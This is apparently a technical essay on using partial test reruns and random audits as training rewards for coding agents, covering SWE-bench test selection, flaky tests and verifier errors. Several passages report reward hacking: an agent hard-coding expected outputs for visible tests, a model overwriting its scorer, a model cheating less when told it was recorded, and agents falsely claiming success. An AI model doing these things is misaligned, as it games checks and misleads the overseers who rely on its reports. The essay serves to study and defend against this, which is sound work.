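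The 40 extra tests are meant to reveal gaps in the map, such as the missing entry for settings.json in the earlier example. They are unnecessary if the map is complete and the other conditions for safe selection hold. If 100 of the 512 rollouts in a step each break one test that the map misses, the extra tests catch about two of them. The other 98 or so go undetected, but two failures in supposedly unaffected tests are enough for the developer to conclude that the map is wrong.

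To estimate the total number of failures, the checker counts each failure among the affected tests once and each failure among the others 48.5 times, because it ran only 40 of the 1,940 others. Three failures in the first group and one in the second would give an estimate of 51.5 failures. If all the tests pass, the report should give the two groups separately, as "60 of 60 affected tests and 40 of 1,940 others". From the 40 passes, the checker can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 139 of the 1,940 others would fail.

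### False alarms from flaky tests

A partial rerun of correct code is less likely than a full one to hit a random failure, but this advantage disappears over a whole training step. Suppose again that each test fails by chance once in 1,000 runs. Running 100 tests on each of 512 rollouts takes 51,200 test runs, about as many as rerunning the full suite on 26 rollouts. Either way, about 51 tests fail by chance, spread over about 49 rollouts with sampled tests and about 22 with full reruns. If 51 rollouts have each broken one test, either method finds only two or three of those real failures. A checker that treated every failure as real would therefore mostly punish honest rollouts.

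Repeating each failing test twice solves the problem in this example and takes about 100 extra test runs. But flakiness is usually concentrated in certain tests. Leong and colleagues report that 16 percent of Google's tests were flaky to some degree, and that flakiness caused 84 percent of all switches between passing and failing. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 tests each fail 30 percent of the time and the rest are reliable. Even if the checker counts a test as failing only after three failures in a row, a full rerun of correct code raises a false alarm 67 percent of the time. A random sample of 100 tests raises one 5 percent of the time, because it includes only two of the flaky tests on average.

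It is better to find the flaky tests before training starts. A test that fails 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of failing at least once in ten runs on the unchanged code, so ten full runs would identify all but about one of the 40. Ten runs of a 10-minute suite take 100 minutes per project snapshot, and every rollout that starts from the snapshot can use the results. The checker can leave those tests out of the random draw, but it should list them as unchecked, since an agent may have broken code that no other test covers.

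## Fixed test subsets in benchmarks and training rewards

Partial reruns are already common in work on coding agents. SWE-bench scores every patch with a partial rerun, and several developers have used them to compute training rewards. Most of these systems use a fixed subset of tests, so a fault that the subset misses goes undetected every time it occurs.

### How SWE-bench chooses its tests

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, a set of edits in which a project's developers fixed a reported bug and changed some tests to match. To score an agent's patch, the benchmark's scripts apply the developers' test edits and run only the test files those edits changed, though these files can hold many tests. The patch counts as correct if the tests pass.

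The developers' fix therefore determines which tests run, whatever the agent changes. Suppose the shop's developers fixed a rounding bug in tax.py and edited only the test file for taxes. An agent fixes the same bug by rounding the total in cart.py, and accidentally breaks the discount on large orders. SWE-bench's rule would run the tax tests and skip the cart tests, so the agent's change to cart.py would go untested. A regression can go undetected even if the agent edits tax.py, as the developers did, because the cart and the receipt also use tax.py and their tests don't run.

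The rule suits a benchmark in that every agent faces the same tests, and those tests are likely to concern the reported bug. It is much weaker as a check for regressions.

### What the rest of the suite finds

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how much the rule misses. For each accepted patch from three tools on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they ran every available test file in the project, once with the agent's patch and once with the developers' fix. They counted a test against the agent if it passed with the developers' fix and failed with the agent's patch. To remove flaky tests, they ran each such test 20 more times with the developers' fix. They also excluded patches that failed only tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces.

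| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed other existing tests | Resolution rate before | Resolution rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

Across the three tools, 68 of 877 accepted patches broke something that an existing test could detect. The resolution rates (the shares of tasks solved) fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

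The tools had already failed the other 623 attempts. Even if all of those produced a patch, SWE-bench's tests caught at most 623 of 691 patches that the full suite would reject, or 90 percent. The catch rate for regressions alone is probably much lower, because many of the 623 presumably failed a fail-to-pass test without breaking anything else.

A few of the 68 failures may come from flaky tests. Twenty repeats will expose a test that fails 30 percent of the time, but a test that fails once in 100 runs has an 82 percent chance of passing all 20. Ding and colleagues found almost no flakiness in the tests that SWE-bench runs, but their result doesn't cover the tests that SWE-bench leaves out.

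CodeStory's patch for the task django-13279 passed the tests in the files that the developers had edited, but it caused a regression. The website framework Django stores session data about each visitor in encoded form, and it was supposed to use its older encoding whenever a particular setting selected an older algorithm. The patch failed an existing test of the function that decodes the older format, apparently because the new encoder was incompatible with the old decoder.

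Under the usual conditions, a safe selection based on the agent's own patch would have included that test and caught the other 67 patches too. They were missed because the tests were selected based on the developers' change, and a checker could avoid this without running the whole suite.

*RepoClean* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, avoids the problem but requires more testing. Its construction pipeline first runs up to ten randomly chosen test files to check that the environment works. It then runs all the collected test files, each in a new container, and keeps the ones that pass as a fixed validation set. That set is as permanent as SWE-bench's, but it doesn't depend on which tests somebody edited.

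### Different behaviour and missing tests

The study of SWE-bench Verified also found that 29.6 percent of accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fix under newly written tests. This larger figure is easy to mistake for the share of wrong patches.

Wang, Pradel and Liu generated these tests with a tool called PatchDiff. It looks for functions that existing tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it for a test that passes under one patch and fails under the other. To exclude flaky tests, PatchDiff runs each candidate 20 times under each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time under one and fails at least once under the other.

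PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches. Running all the existing tests would have missed 215 of these, or 83 percent. PatchDiff missed 23 of the 68 patches that the existing tests caught, so neither method can replace the other.

Some differences are plainly errors. In the mathematics library SymPy, a bug caused an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also let users create points that did have imaginary coordinates.

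The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and found 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the bug reports didn't specify the behaviour in enough detail. Half of the 22 wrong patches had already failed in the full run. Extrapolating from this sample, the researchers estimate that 11 percent of all accepted patches are wrong, and the existing tests expose 7.8 percent. On that estimate, a full rerun finds about 70 percent of the wrong patches that SWE-bench accepts. The share is lower if many of the undecided patches are also wrong.

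Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, studied missing tests on a larger scale. They used language models to strengthen the tests in two stages:

1. Find code related to the developers' fix that no test runs, and write tests that run it.
2. Write plausible but wrong versions of the fix that still pass, and add tests that reject them.

The second stage matters because a test can run a line of code without checking whether its result is right. In the task django-10973, Django had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion to text and still passed the test, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

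The strengthened tests rejected 19.8 percent (2,184 of 11,041) of the patches from 30 leading agents that had already been accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place. The method strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

This 19.8 percent is less certain than the 7.8 percent, because language models wrote the new tests and helped decide which behaviour counted as wrong. Yu and colleagues took precautions, such as loosening tests tied too closely to the developers' own solution, but some rejected patches may still be acceptable. For instance, whether Django must handle a numeric password is partly a matter of opinion. The two figures also come from different agents, so the difference between them is not meaningful. But where the strengthened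 tests are right and the existing suite has no test for the fault, rerunning that suite, in part or in full, cannot detect the fault.

### Training rewards for software tasks

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks with runnable environments. A rollout received a reward of 1 if its patch passed "a selected sample of tests", both pass-to-pass and fail-to-pass, within five minutes, compared with the official SWE-bench limit of 30 minutes. Together AI doesn't say how it chose the sample, whether the sample stayed the same throughout training, or how many faulty patches passed those tests.

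The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42 percent in 200 training steps, so rerunning only some of the tests can be enough for an agent to learn from. But SWE-bench also runs only some of the tests, so the higher score doesn't show whether the agent learned to avoid regressions that those tests miss.

Jiang and colleagues' limit for computing the reward is also five minutes. Under either limit, the agent learns nothing from a project whose selected tests take longer.

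An even smaller subset would contain only tests for the reported bug. *SWE-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward that needs no test runs, describes the usual practice as running a fail-to-pass test at the end of the rollout. If a training system ran no other tests, the agent could break other parts of the program without lowering its reward.

Other systems run every test attached to a task. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for passing all of them as the standard recipe for software agents. These tests may still be only a subset of the project's suite, since whoever builds the task decides which tests to attach.

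Xu and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of tests passed, which a random sample of tests can estimate without bias. Training with that reward collapsed early, while the all-or-nothing reward raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0 to 34.6 percent. They point out that most tests already pass before the agent starts, so the share mainly rewards leaving the code unchanged. Estimating that share accurately from a sample is therefore not much use for training.

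The paper's own method groups tests that fail on exactly the same patches, then gives a group more weight when fewer kinds of patches pass it. This raised the score to 38.3 percent. The grouping needs the result of every test on every patch, so it saves no testing time. It might still help a developer choose a subset, because tests that always fail together are largely redundant. But those tests could stop being redundant when the agent starts making different mistakes.

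### Training rewards for contest problems

Most published detail about test subsets concerns programming contests, where a dependency map is little help because every test runs the same short program. Developers therefore choose tests by their inputs, at random, or by the errors the tests expose.

Agentica trained its DeepCoder model on about 24,000 problems. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model earned a reward only if its program passed a problem's 15 most challenging tests within 6 to 12 seconds. The developers judged difficulty by the length of the input, which doesn't change, so this rule selects the same 15 tests every time.

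Long inputs are good at exposing slow programs but worse at exposing programs that crash on very short inputs, such as an empty list. The descriptions of DeepCoder don't report how many wrong programs pass the 15 tests but fail others.

Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a model trained on the same problems using every test, an average of hundreds per problem. Separate machines ran the tests while the model wrote its next programs, so testing didn't delay training. Because the two models started from different base models, comparing their scores would show little about the two testing rules.

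Nous Research also considered running the three to five hardest tests first and stopping at the first failure. This gives the same verdict as a full run and saves time on wrong programs. But the plan required a new container for each test, and Nous Research decided the overhead would be too high. Running the hardest tests first inside a single container should avoid most of that overhead.

In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated an average of 86 tests per problem but randomly sampled 16 of them for their training experiment. They describe the sampling as part of preparing the data, which suggests that they drew the 16 tests once and kept them. By the formula for random samples, 16 of 86 tests have a 19 percent chance of catching a program that fails one of the 86, a 65 percent chance if it fails five, and an 89 percent chance if it fails ten.

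Fu and colleagues compared training on 16 of their own tests with training on 16 from the original collections. The model trained on their tests scored 59.1 percent on a contest benchmark, against 57.3 percent for the other. They did not compare the 16 tests with all 86. They also report that their tests rejected 87.8 percent of incorrect programs, but that figure is for the generated tests as a whole. Their generator is meant to produce 80 ordinary inputs and 20 edge cases per problem, so a random 16 would contain about three edge cases and would usually miss a mistake that shows up in only one.

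*Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a test subset that changes from one group of answers to the next. For each group of answers to a problem, the training system picks 20 tests at random and uses them for every answer in the group. This keeps the comparison fair, because if two identical faulty programs were run on different tests, one might pass and the other fail, and the system would score one higher.

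The shared draw also makes repeated faults harder to catch. If 64 rollouts break the same test and each faces its own 5 percent sample, the chance of catching at least one is 96 percent, as in the earlier example. If the rollouts come in eight groups of eight and each group shares a sample, there are only eight draws and the chance falls to 34 percent. The average number of rollouts caught is the same in both cases, because a draw that includes the broken test fails all eight rollouts in the group. *Magistral* gives no measurement of what the 20 tests miss.

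### Choosing tests by the errors they catch

Of these training projects, only *Themis*, a system for generating contest tests, directly compares the full set with the reduced one. Ye, Liu and colleagues had language models of different sizes write wrong solutions to each problem, imitating programmers of different skill levels. They kept tests that exposed errors in these solutions, along with the longest inputs, to catch slow programs, and the shortest, to catch boundary errors. They filled the rest of the set at random, which gave a fixed subset of about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of the original number.

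With the strongest test-writing model, DeepSeek-R1, the full set caught 95.6 percent of wrong solutions and the reduced set caught 94.7 percent. Across all 11 test-writing models, the loss was between 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points. That is small for running only a fifth of the tests, but with DeepSeek-R1 the share of wrong solutions getting through still rose from 4.4 to 5.3 percent, an increase of about a fifth.

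The result is probably optimistic for training, because Ye and colleagues measured detection on wrong solutions that they had produced by the same method they used to choose the tests. An agent in training may make other mistakes, and rewards for passing a fixed set favour the mistakes that the set misses. Models trained with the reduced sets scored about one point higher on average than models trained with the original tests. But the original sets were often very small, with five tests or fewer for about 40 percent of the problems. The gain shows that better tests help, but the effect of reducing the sets is unknown because no model was trained with the full *Themis* sets.

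Without such careful selection, 20 tests may catch fewer errors. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), the first 20 inputs that a coding agent wrote exposed an average of 83.8 percent of the submissions known to be wrong across 24 contest problems, and later inputs exposed more. *Themis* used different wrong programs, so the gap between 84 and 95 percent doesn't measure how much error-guided selection helps.

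Some newer training reports suggest that contest problems hardly need a test subset. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards fast programs, but first runs each one on every usable test for the problem and gives no reward if any test fails. It uses a subset only to measure speed, which it does on the single largest test. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an all-or-nothing reward for 2,048 programs per training step. Checking them takes 427 seconds on 384 processor cores, or about 80 core-seconds per program. At that rate, the 512-core cluster that Jiang and colleagues used could check all 2,048 in a little over five minutes.

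## How training teaches an agent which tests are checked

An agent can adapt to a fixed subset of tests without intending to cheat or knowing that the subset exists. A rollout that breaks only tests outside the subset earns the same reward as a correct one, so training makes the behavior that produced it more common. How much the agent adapts depends mostly on whether the check misses the same faults every time and on how easily the agent can produce those faults.

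### Learning from a subset the agent never sees

Suppose a project has 100 tests, the checker runs 20 of them, and an agent finds a shortcut that breaks five. If the 20 tests never change and include none of the five, the agent earns full reward every time it uses the shortcut. If the checker instead draws 20 tests at random for each rollout, the shortcut passes with probability C(95, 20)/C(100, 20), or about 32 percent. A shortcut that breaks only one test still passes 80 percent of the time.

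A fixed subset drawn at random also has a 32 percent chance of missing all five broken tests, so the two methods look equally good before training starts. But the fixed subset is drawn only once, so if it misses those tests, no later rollout can reveal them.

GRPO computes a training signal for each rollout by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the rollout's choices more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows the average result before the division, for a group of eight rollouts at two stages. Early in training, one rollout is correct, three use the shortcut and four fail whatever tests the checker runs. Later, two are correct and six use the shortcut.

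| | Fixed tests that miss the fault | Redrawn tests, five broken | Redrawn tests, one broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, correct rollout | +0.50 | +0.76 | +0.58 |
| Early, shortcut | +0.50 | +0.07 | +0.38 |
| Later, correct rollout | 0 | +0.51 | +0.15 |
| Later, shortcut | 0 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

With fixed tests, training reinforces each shortcut as strongly as the correct rollout, and there are three times as many shortcuts. Once all eight rollouts pass, there is no training signal left to move the agent back towards correct work. With redrawn tests, the shortcut also becomes more common at first, because sometimes passing earns more reward than always failing. It becomes less common once outright failures are rare, but only slowly if it breaks a single test.

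Drawing a new random sample of tests each time doesn't remove the incentive to exploit them. The agent is still rewarded when the sample misses a fault, which happens more often with faults that break few tests. Training may therefore leave the agent with the faults that a random sample is worst at finding.

### Random and persistent errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in the checks used for training. A random error is equally likely for every wrong answer (or for every correct one). A systematic error depends on the task or on something in the answer, so a model can learn to trigger it. Running a fixed subset of tests produces persistent systematic errors, because the same faulty patch passes every time. Drawing a new sample of tests for each check produces errors that are partly random and partly systematic, because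 the verdict on a patch varies but patches that break fewer tests pass more often.

In theory, random errors in a check do little harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe training as a kind of natural selection, in which behaviour that scores above the group's average spreads. They summarize a check by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, provided the model sometimes finds a correct one. If J is zero, wrong answers persist, and if J is negative, they take over.

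For a check that never rejects correct work, the share of wrong answers late in training is about 4/(η²Jt²), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps, so the time needed to reach a given low share is proportional to 1/√J. In the example with redrawn tests, J is 0.68 for the shortcut that breaks five tests, and getting rid of it would take about 1.2 times as long as with the full suite. For the shortcut that breaks a single test, J is 0.2 and it would take about 2.2 times as long. With the fixed tests, J is zero for any shortcut they miss, and more training doesn't help. A fixed subset may still have a high average J because it catches most other faults.

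Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and flipped the test results of randomly chosen groups of rollouts. They made a new random choice each time a problem came up again. With up to 20 percent of groups flipped, the model's final score was within 1 point of the 89.0 percent it reached with correct results. With 30 percent flipped it was 2 points lower, and with 40 percent or more it was substantially lower. These estimates are rough, and the data at 20 percent are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

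Flipping a whole group is a mild error. It reverses every comparison in the group, so if it happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one and still points the right way when p is below one half. Flipping 10 percent of individual rollouts did more damage, lowering the final score from 88.4 to 86.3 percent, though that figure comes from only two runs. Plesner and colleagues note that none of these experiments models a persistent blind spot. Their flips also reject correct work, whereas a partial rerun with reliable tests errs only by accepting faulty work.

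Systematic errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an otherwise perfect check with deliberate mistakes added. The table gives the share of correct answers after training for two small models, which started at 21 and 16 percent.

| Wrong answers that the check accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
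| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10 percent of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and they stopped improving once nearly every answer earned a reward. Models rewarded for "python" wrote text that looked like a program and made up its output. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it accompanied correct answers. Behaviour that conflicted with the task caused collapse if it was common and usually faded if it was rare.

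The check's initial error rate poorly predicted the damage to the models. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, the check made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and similarly concludes that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

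A checking error that the model can trigger does less harm if it works only some of the time. When the check accepted wrong answers containing "python" 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect check. This is good evidence for redrawing the sample of tests. But a fault that breaks only one test passes a 20 percent sample 80 percent of the time, and a checker would have to run half the suite to lower that to 50 percent. The 50 percent figure also comes from small models doing arithmetic, so it shouldn't be treated as a general threshold.

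Occasional use of a perfect check also helped. One every tenth step was mostly enough to keep the models from levelling off early, but preventing the "python" collapse took one every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty check then accepted every answer and gave no training signal, so the models learned from the steps with the perfect check.

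### Persistent errors in an ordinary test suite

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Zhang trained two copies of a model on the same 250 exercises. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing about 100 extra tests per exercise instead. Zhang chose the main analysis before running the comparison and repeated the comparison with two other models.

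After 400 steps, the copy trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward but did only 0.20 points worse on new exercises. The true difference on new exercises is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model.

Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes from the main model, which are programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests, and classed 48 percent as definitely wrong. Most of the rest had other explanations, such as an extra test that rejected acceptable code. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every pass was a false pass, so training in those groups encouraged only programs that failed the extra tests.

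False passes did not become more common during training, even in the two models that Zhang trained for 800 steps, though a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing errors but did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

This is the best evidence that persistent errors can be fairly harmless, but it covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions, where a false pass on one exercise doesn't help much on the next. Coding agents may differ in a way Zhang's experiment doesn't test, because many of their training tasks can come from the same project. If a checker never runs that project's slow integration tests, a habit that breaks them could earn rewards across all of those tasks.

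Even a check that catches most wrong programs can give many of its rewards to wrong ones. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) ran two models' contest programs on the few tests published with each problem. The tests caught 82 to 91 percent of the wrong programs, but 20 to 67 percent of the programs that passed were still wrong, because correct ones were rare. The researchers therefore trained only on the failures, making failed programs less likely, but by a smaller amount when few others in the group passed.

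After this training, the smaller model solved 50.5 percent of problems on one contest benchmark in at least one of 16 tries, compared with 43.8 percent after GRPO. The method stops direct rewards for shortcuts, but it doesn't make an undetected shortcut less likely. The main measure also favours variety because only one try has to succeed, so the advantage may be smaller for an agent that gets a single try.

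### A check that reads only two digits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a clear example of a fixed check rewarding wrong answers. They gave a small language model six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits to make a 12-digit answer. The check compared only the last two digits. Every prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned full reward.

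Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 answers per round. In some runs, they audited a random sample of accepted answers by comparing all 12 digits with the correct answer. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted by the check | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
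| GRPO, no audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Auditing every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Auditing half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Without audits, the reward rose to almost its maximum while the model nearly stopped solving the task. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took 72 audits per run instead of 293. Auditing half did slightly worse than auditing a quarter, probably by chance, since results varied by several points between runs.

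The audits changed the training update. Moya and colleagues estimated which change to the model's parameters would make accepted errors more common, then moved the parameters the opposite way. At an audit rate of one quarter, they counted each error found four times to account for errors that nobody audited. They also removed the part of the correction that would have changed the overall acceptance rate. This helped early in training but made little difference to the final result.

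They also work out when accepted errors gain ground on correct answers. Let G stand for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. For each group, let s be the average direction in which to change the parameters to make its answers more likely. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then in an idealized version of training q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

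The product (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The term with q is never negative and tends to grow as errors become more common, so a shortcut can spread faster as it becomes more common. In simulations of a simpler problem, correctness rose throughout when q started at 10 percent, rose and then fell at 30 percent, and fell from the beginning at 50 percent. This is a reason to look for shortcuts before training, while they are still rare.

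Monitoring the training more closely can't replace audits. Two projects could differ only in their unchecked tests, with the agent's code passing all of them in one project and failing some in the other. The agent would receive the same rewards in both and learn in the same way, so the training records would be the same. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only those records can tell the two cases apart. A person who reads the code might notice a fault, but they would be using knowledge of what the program should do that the records don't contain.

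Cheating is unusually easy in this experiment because every prompt contains the hint and the model has already practised copying it. The audits are also perfect, whereas an audit that runs a full test suite can still miss bugs.

### Visible and hidden tests in larger projects

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in more realistic work. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a visible test suite that checks features one at a time. A hidden suite checks combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join tables and group rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

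The gap is the share of visible tests that pass minus the share of hidden tests that pass. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

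Much of this difference, which Zhao and colleagues call a "reward hacking gap", may reflect lack of skill. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but can't make its parts work together would also pass the separate tests and fail the combined ones. *SpecBench* contains evidence for this reading. Weaker models had larger gaps, and deliberate exploits were rare. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for the database task, rose by 25 points for a C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks.

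Other researchers use the term "reward hacking" more carefully. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how reward hacking starts and spreads, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) likewise notes that the *SpecBench* gap measures a difference in test results, while other methods observe cheating directly.

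One case on the compiler task is hard to explain by lack of skill. A search program repeatedly asked an agent for new versions and selected the one with the highest score on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search selected a later version that stored the expected output for the visible tests and passed 97 percent of them, but none of the hidden ones.

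For a checker, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, since the visible tests overstate the quality of the work either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent lacks skill, hiding or redrawing tests won't make it write better software, though it will stop some bad software from earning a reward. *SpecBench* doesn't train any models, and its agents can see the visible tests, so it shows how misleading a known set of tests can be, but not how quickly an agent would adapt to a subset that it can't see.

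### Loopholes and remedies

An agent can learn to exploit any stable pattern in which tests a checker skips. Running the same subset every time creates such a pattern, and a rule that always picks the same kind of test is little better. To prevent this, the checker should draw the tests after the rollout ends, using a source of random numbers outside the agent's environment, and every test should have some chance of being drawn, including the slow ones. The checker should also return only the reward, since the names of failing tests would gradually reveal which tests it runs.

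When developers can't avoid a fixed subset, they can check before training which failures it misses. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These failures predicted false passes in training, which made up 46 percent of rewarded programs on exercises with at least one such failure and 2 percent on the rest. Repairing the tests of 18 of the 250 exercises would have removed about half of the false passes. In a software project, developers could run the full suite on a few attempts at each task and count the failures that the subset misses.

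Ordinary attempts may not reveal every flaw a model could learn to exploit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the check, which means generating many varied answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated search found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 18.4 percent with only one attempt. New tests also need checking, because in the same study 62 percent of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the correct patch.

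Test selection is also vulnerable when the agent can influence the data used to choose which tests run. Besides the dependency map, this data might include each test's past failures or running time, or a list of flaky tests. An agent's patches can change all of these unintentionally. For example, if a patch makes a test unreliable, a checker that automatically drops flaky tests will stop running the one test that could expose the problem.

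As with the dependency map, developers should record this data before training and keep it outside the agent's environment. If a test later becomes slow or unreliable on an agent's patch, the checker should investigate it rather than drop it. Ghosh points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. The danger is greatest when the agent can alter the check. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi list, a model could overwrite the program that scored it. Its rate of cheating eventually reached 99.9 percent, and only 1.2 percent of its answers were correct.

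Audits create a loophole if recognizable features trigger them. Suppose a checker runs the full suite on every patch that changes more than 300 lines, and at first that covers 50 of the 512 rollouts in a training step. If 10 of those 50 are faulty, the audits find them. Training then makes large faulty patches less common, but smaller ones keep earning rewards. After a while the audits may find nothing, even if the agent produces as many faulty patches as before. Rules based on a risk score have the same problem.

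To remedy this, the checker should give every rollout some chance of an audit, whatever its patch looks like. It can still audit suspicious patches more often, but it should report the random audits separately, because only they show how common faults are overall.

The agent also shouldn't be able to tell during a rollout that it will be audited. In Ghosh's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated much less often when the instructions mentioned that the session was recorded. If such a notice, or a different environment, appeared only in audited rollouts, training could teach an agent to behave well only when it saw that sign. To prevent this, developers can run all rollouts in the same kind of environment and choose which ones to audit after they have ended.

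## How often to check and how much to penalize

Random audits discourage false claims only if the penalty for the claims they catch outweighs the reward for those they miss. The amount of checking needed depends on the size of the penalty and the reward for honestly reporting a failure. A heavier penalty reduces the checking needed, but it also punishes an honest agent more for each false alarm.

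### When a false claim stops paying

Suppose an agent finishes a task with some tests still failing. If it claims success and the check misses the failure, it earns 1. If the check exposes the claim, it loses L. If it reports the failure honestly, it earns h. With a detection probability of d, a false claim earns on average

(1 − d) − dL = 1 − d(1 + L).

This is less than h, so lying is unprofitable, when

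d > (1 − h)/(1 + L).

The agent doesn't have to work this out, because reinforcement learning strengthens whichever kind of report earns more reward on average. The table gives the detection probability at which the two kinds earn the same average reward.

| Penalty L | Honest failure earns 0 | Honest failure earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% |

If false claims carry no penalty and honesty earns no reward, an agent never scores lower for making a false claim than for reporting honestly, even if checks catch every false claim. Many training systems work this way because they give a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent reports.

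The penalty needed to deter a false claim depends on the probability of detecting that particular fault, not the average over all faults. In the earlier example, a random sample of 100 tests from a suite of 2,000 catches a patch that breaks one test 5 percent of the time. With a penalty of 9 and h = 0, the sample makes false claims unprofitable only for patches that break at least three tests. Deterring the single-test fault would take a penalty above 19. With the penalty still at 9, rerunning the full suite on a random 11 percent of rollouts would deter all these faults equally. If a fixed subset never runs the broken test, the detection probability d is zero and no penalty is large enough.

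The threshold also assumes that the agent knows its claim is false. If the claim is true with probability r, the checker needs d > (1 − h)/((1 − r)(1 + L)) to deter it. When h = 0 and the claim is equally likely to be true or false, a penalty of 9 requires a detection probability of 20 percent instead of 10, and a penalty of 1 requires 100 percent.

An agent that is unsure of its patch can usually run the tests itself, and a penalty makes that worthwhile. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure, the penalty is 9 and d is 20 percent. Claiming success without running the tests earns 0.8 on average, while running them and reporting the result truthfully earns 0.9.

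### Paying for honest reports of failure

Raising h from 0 to 0.5 halves the checking needed at every penalty. The case for rewarding an agent that stops is strongest when it can't complete the task legitimately. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that if stopping then earns nothing and an agent caught cheating only loses its reward, cheating that takes no effort is never worse for the agent than stopping.

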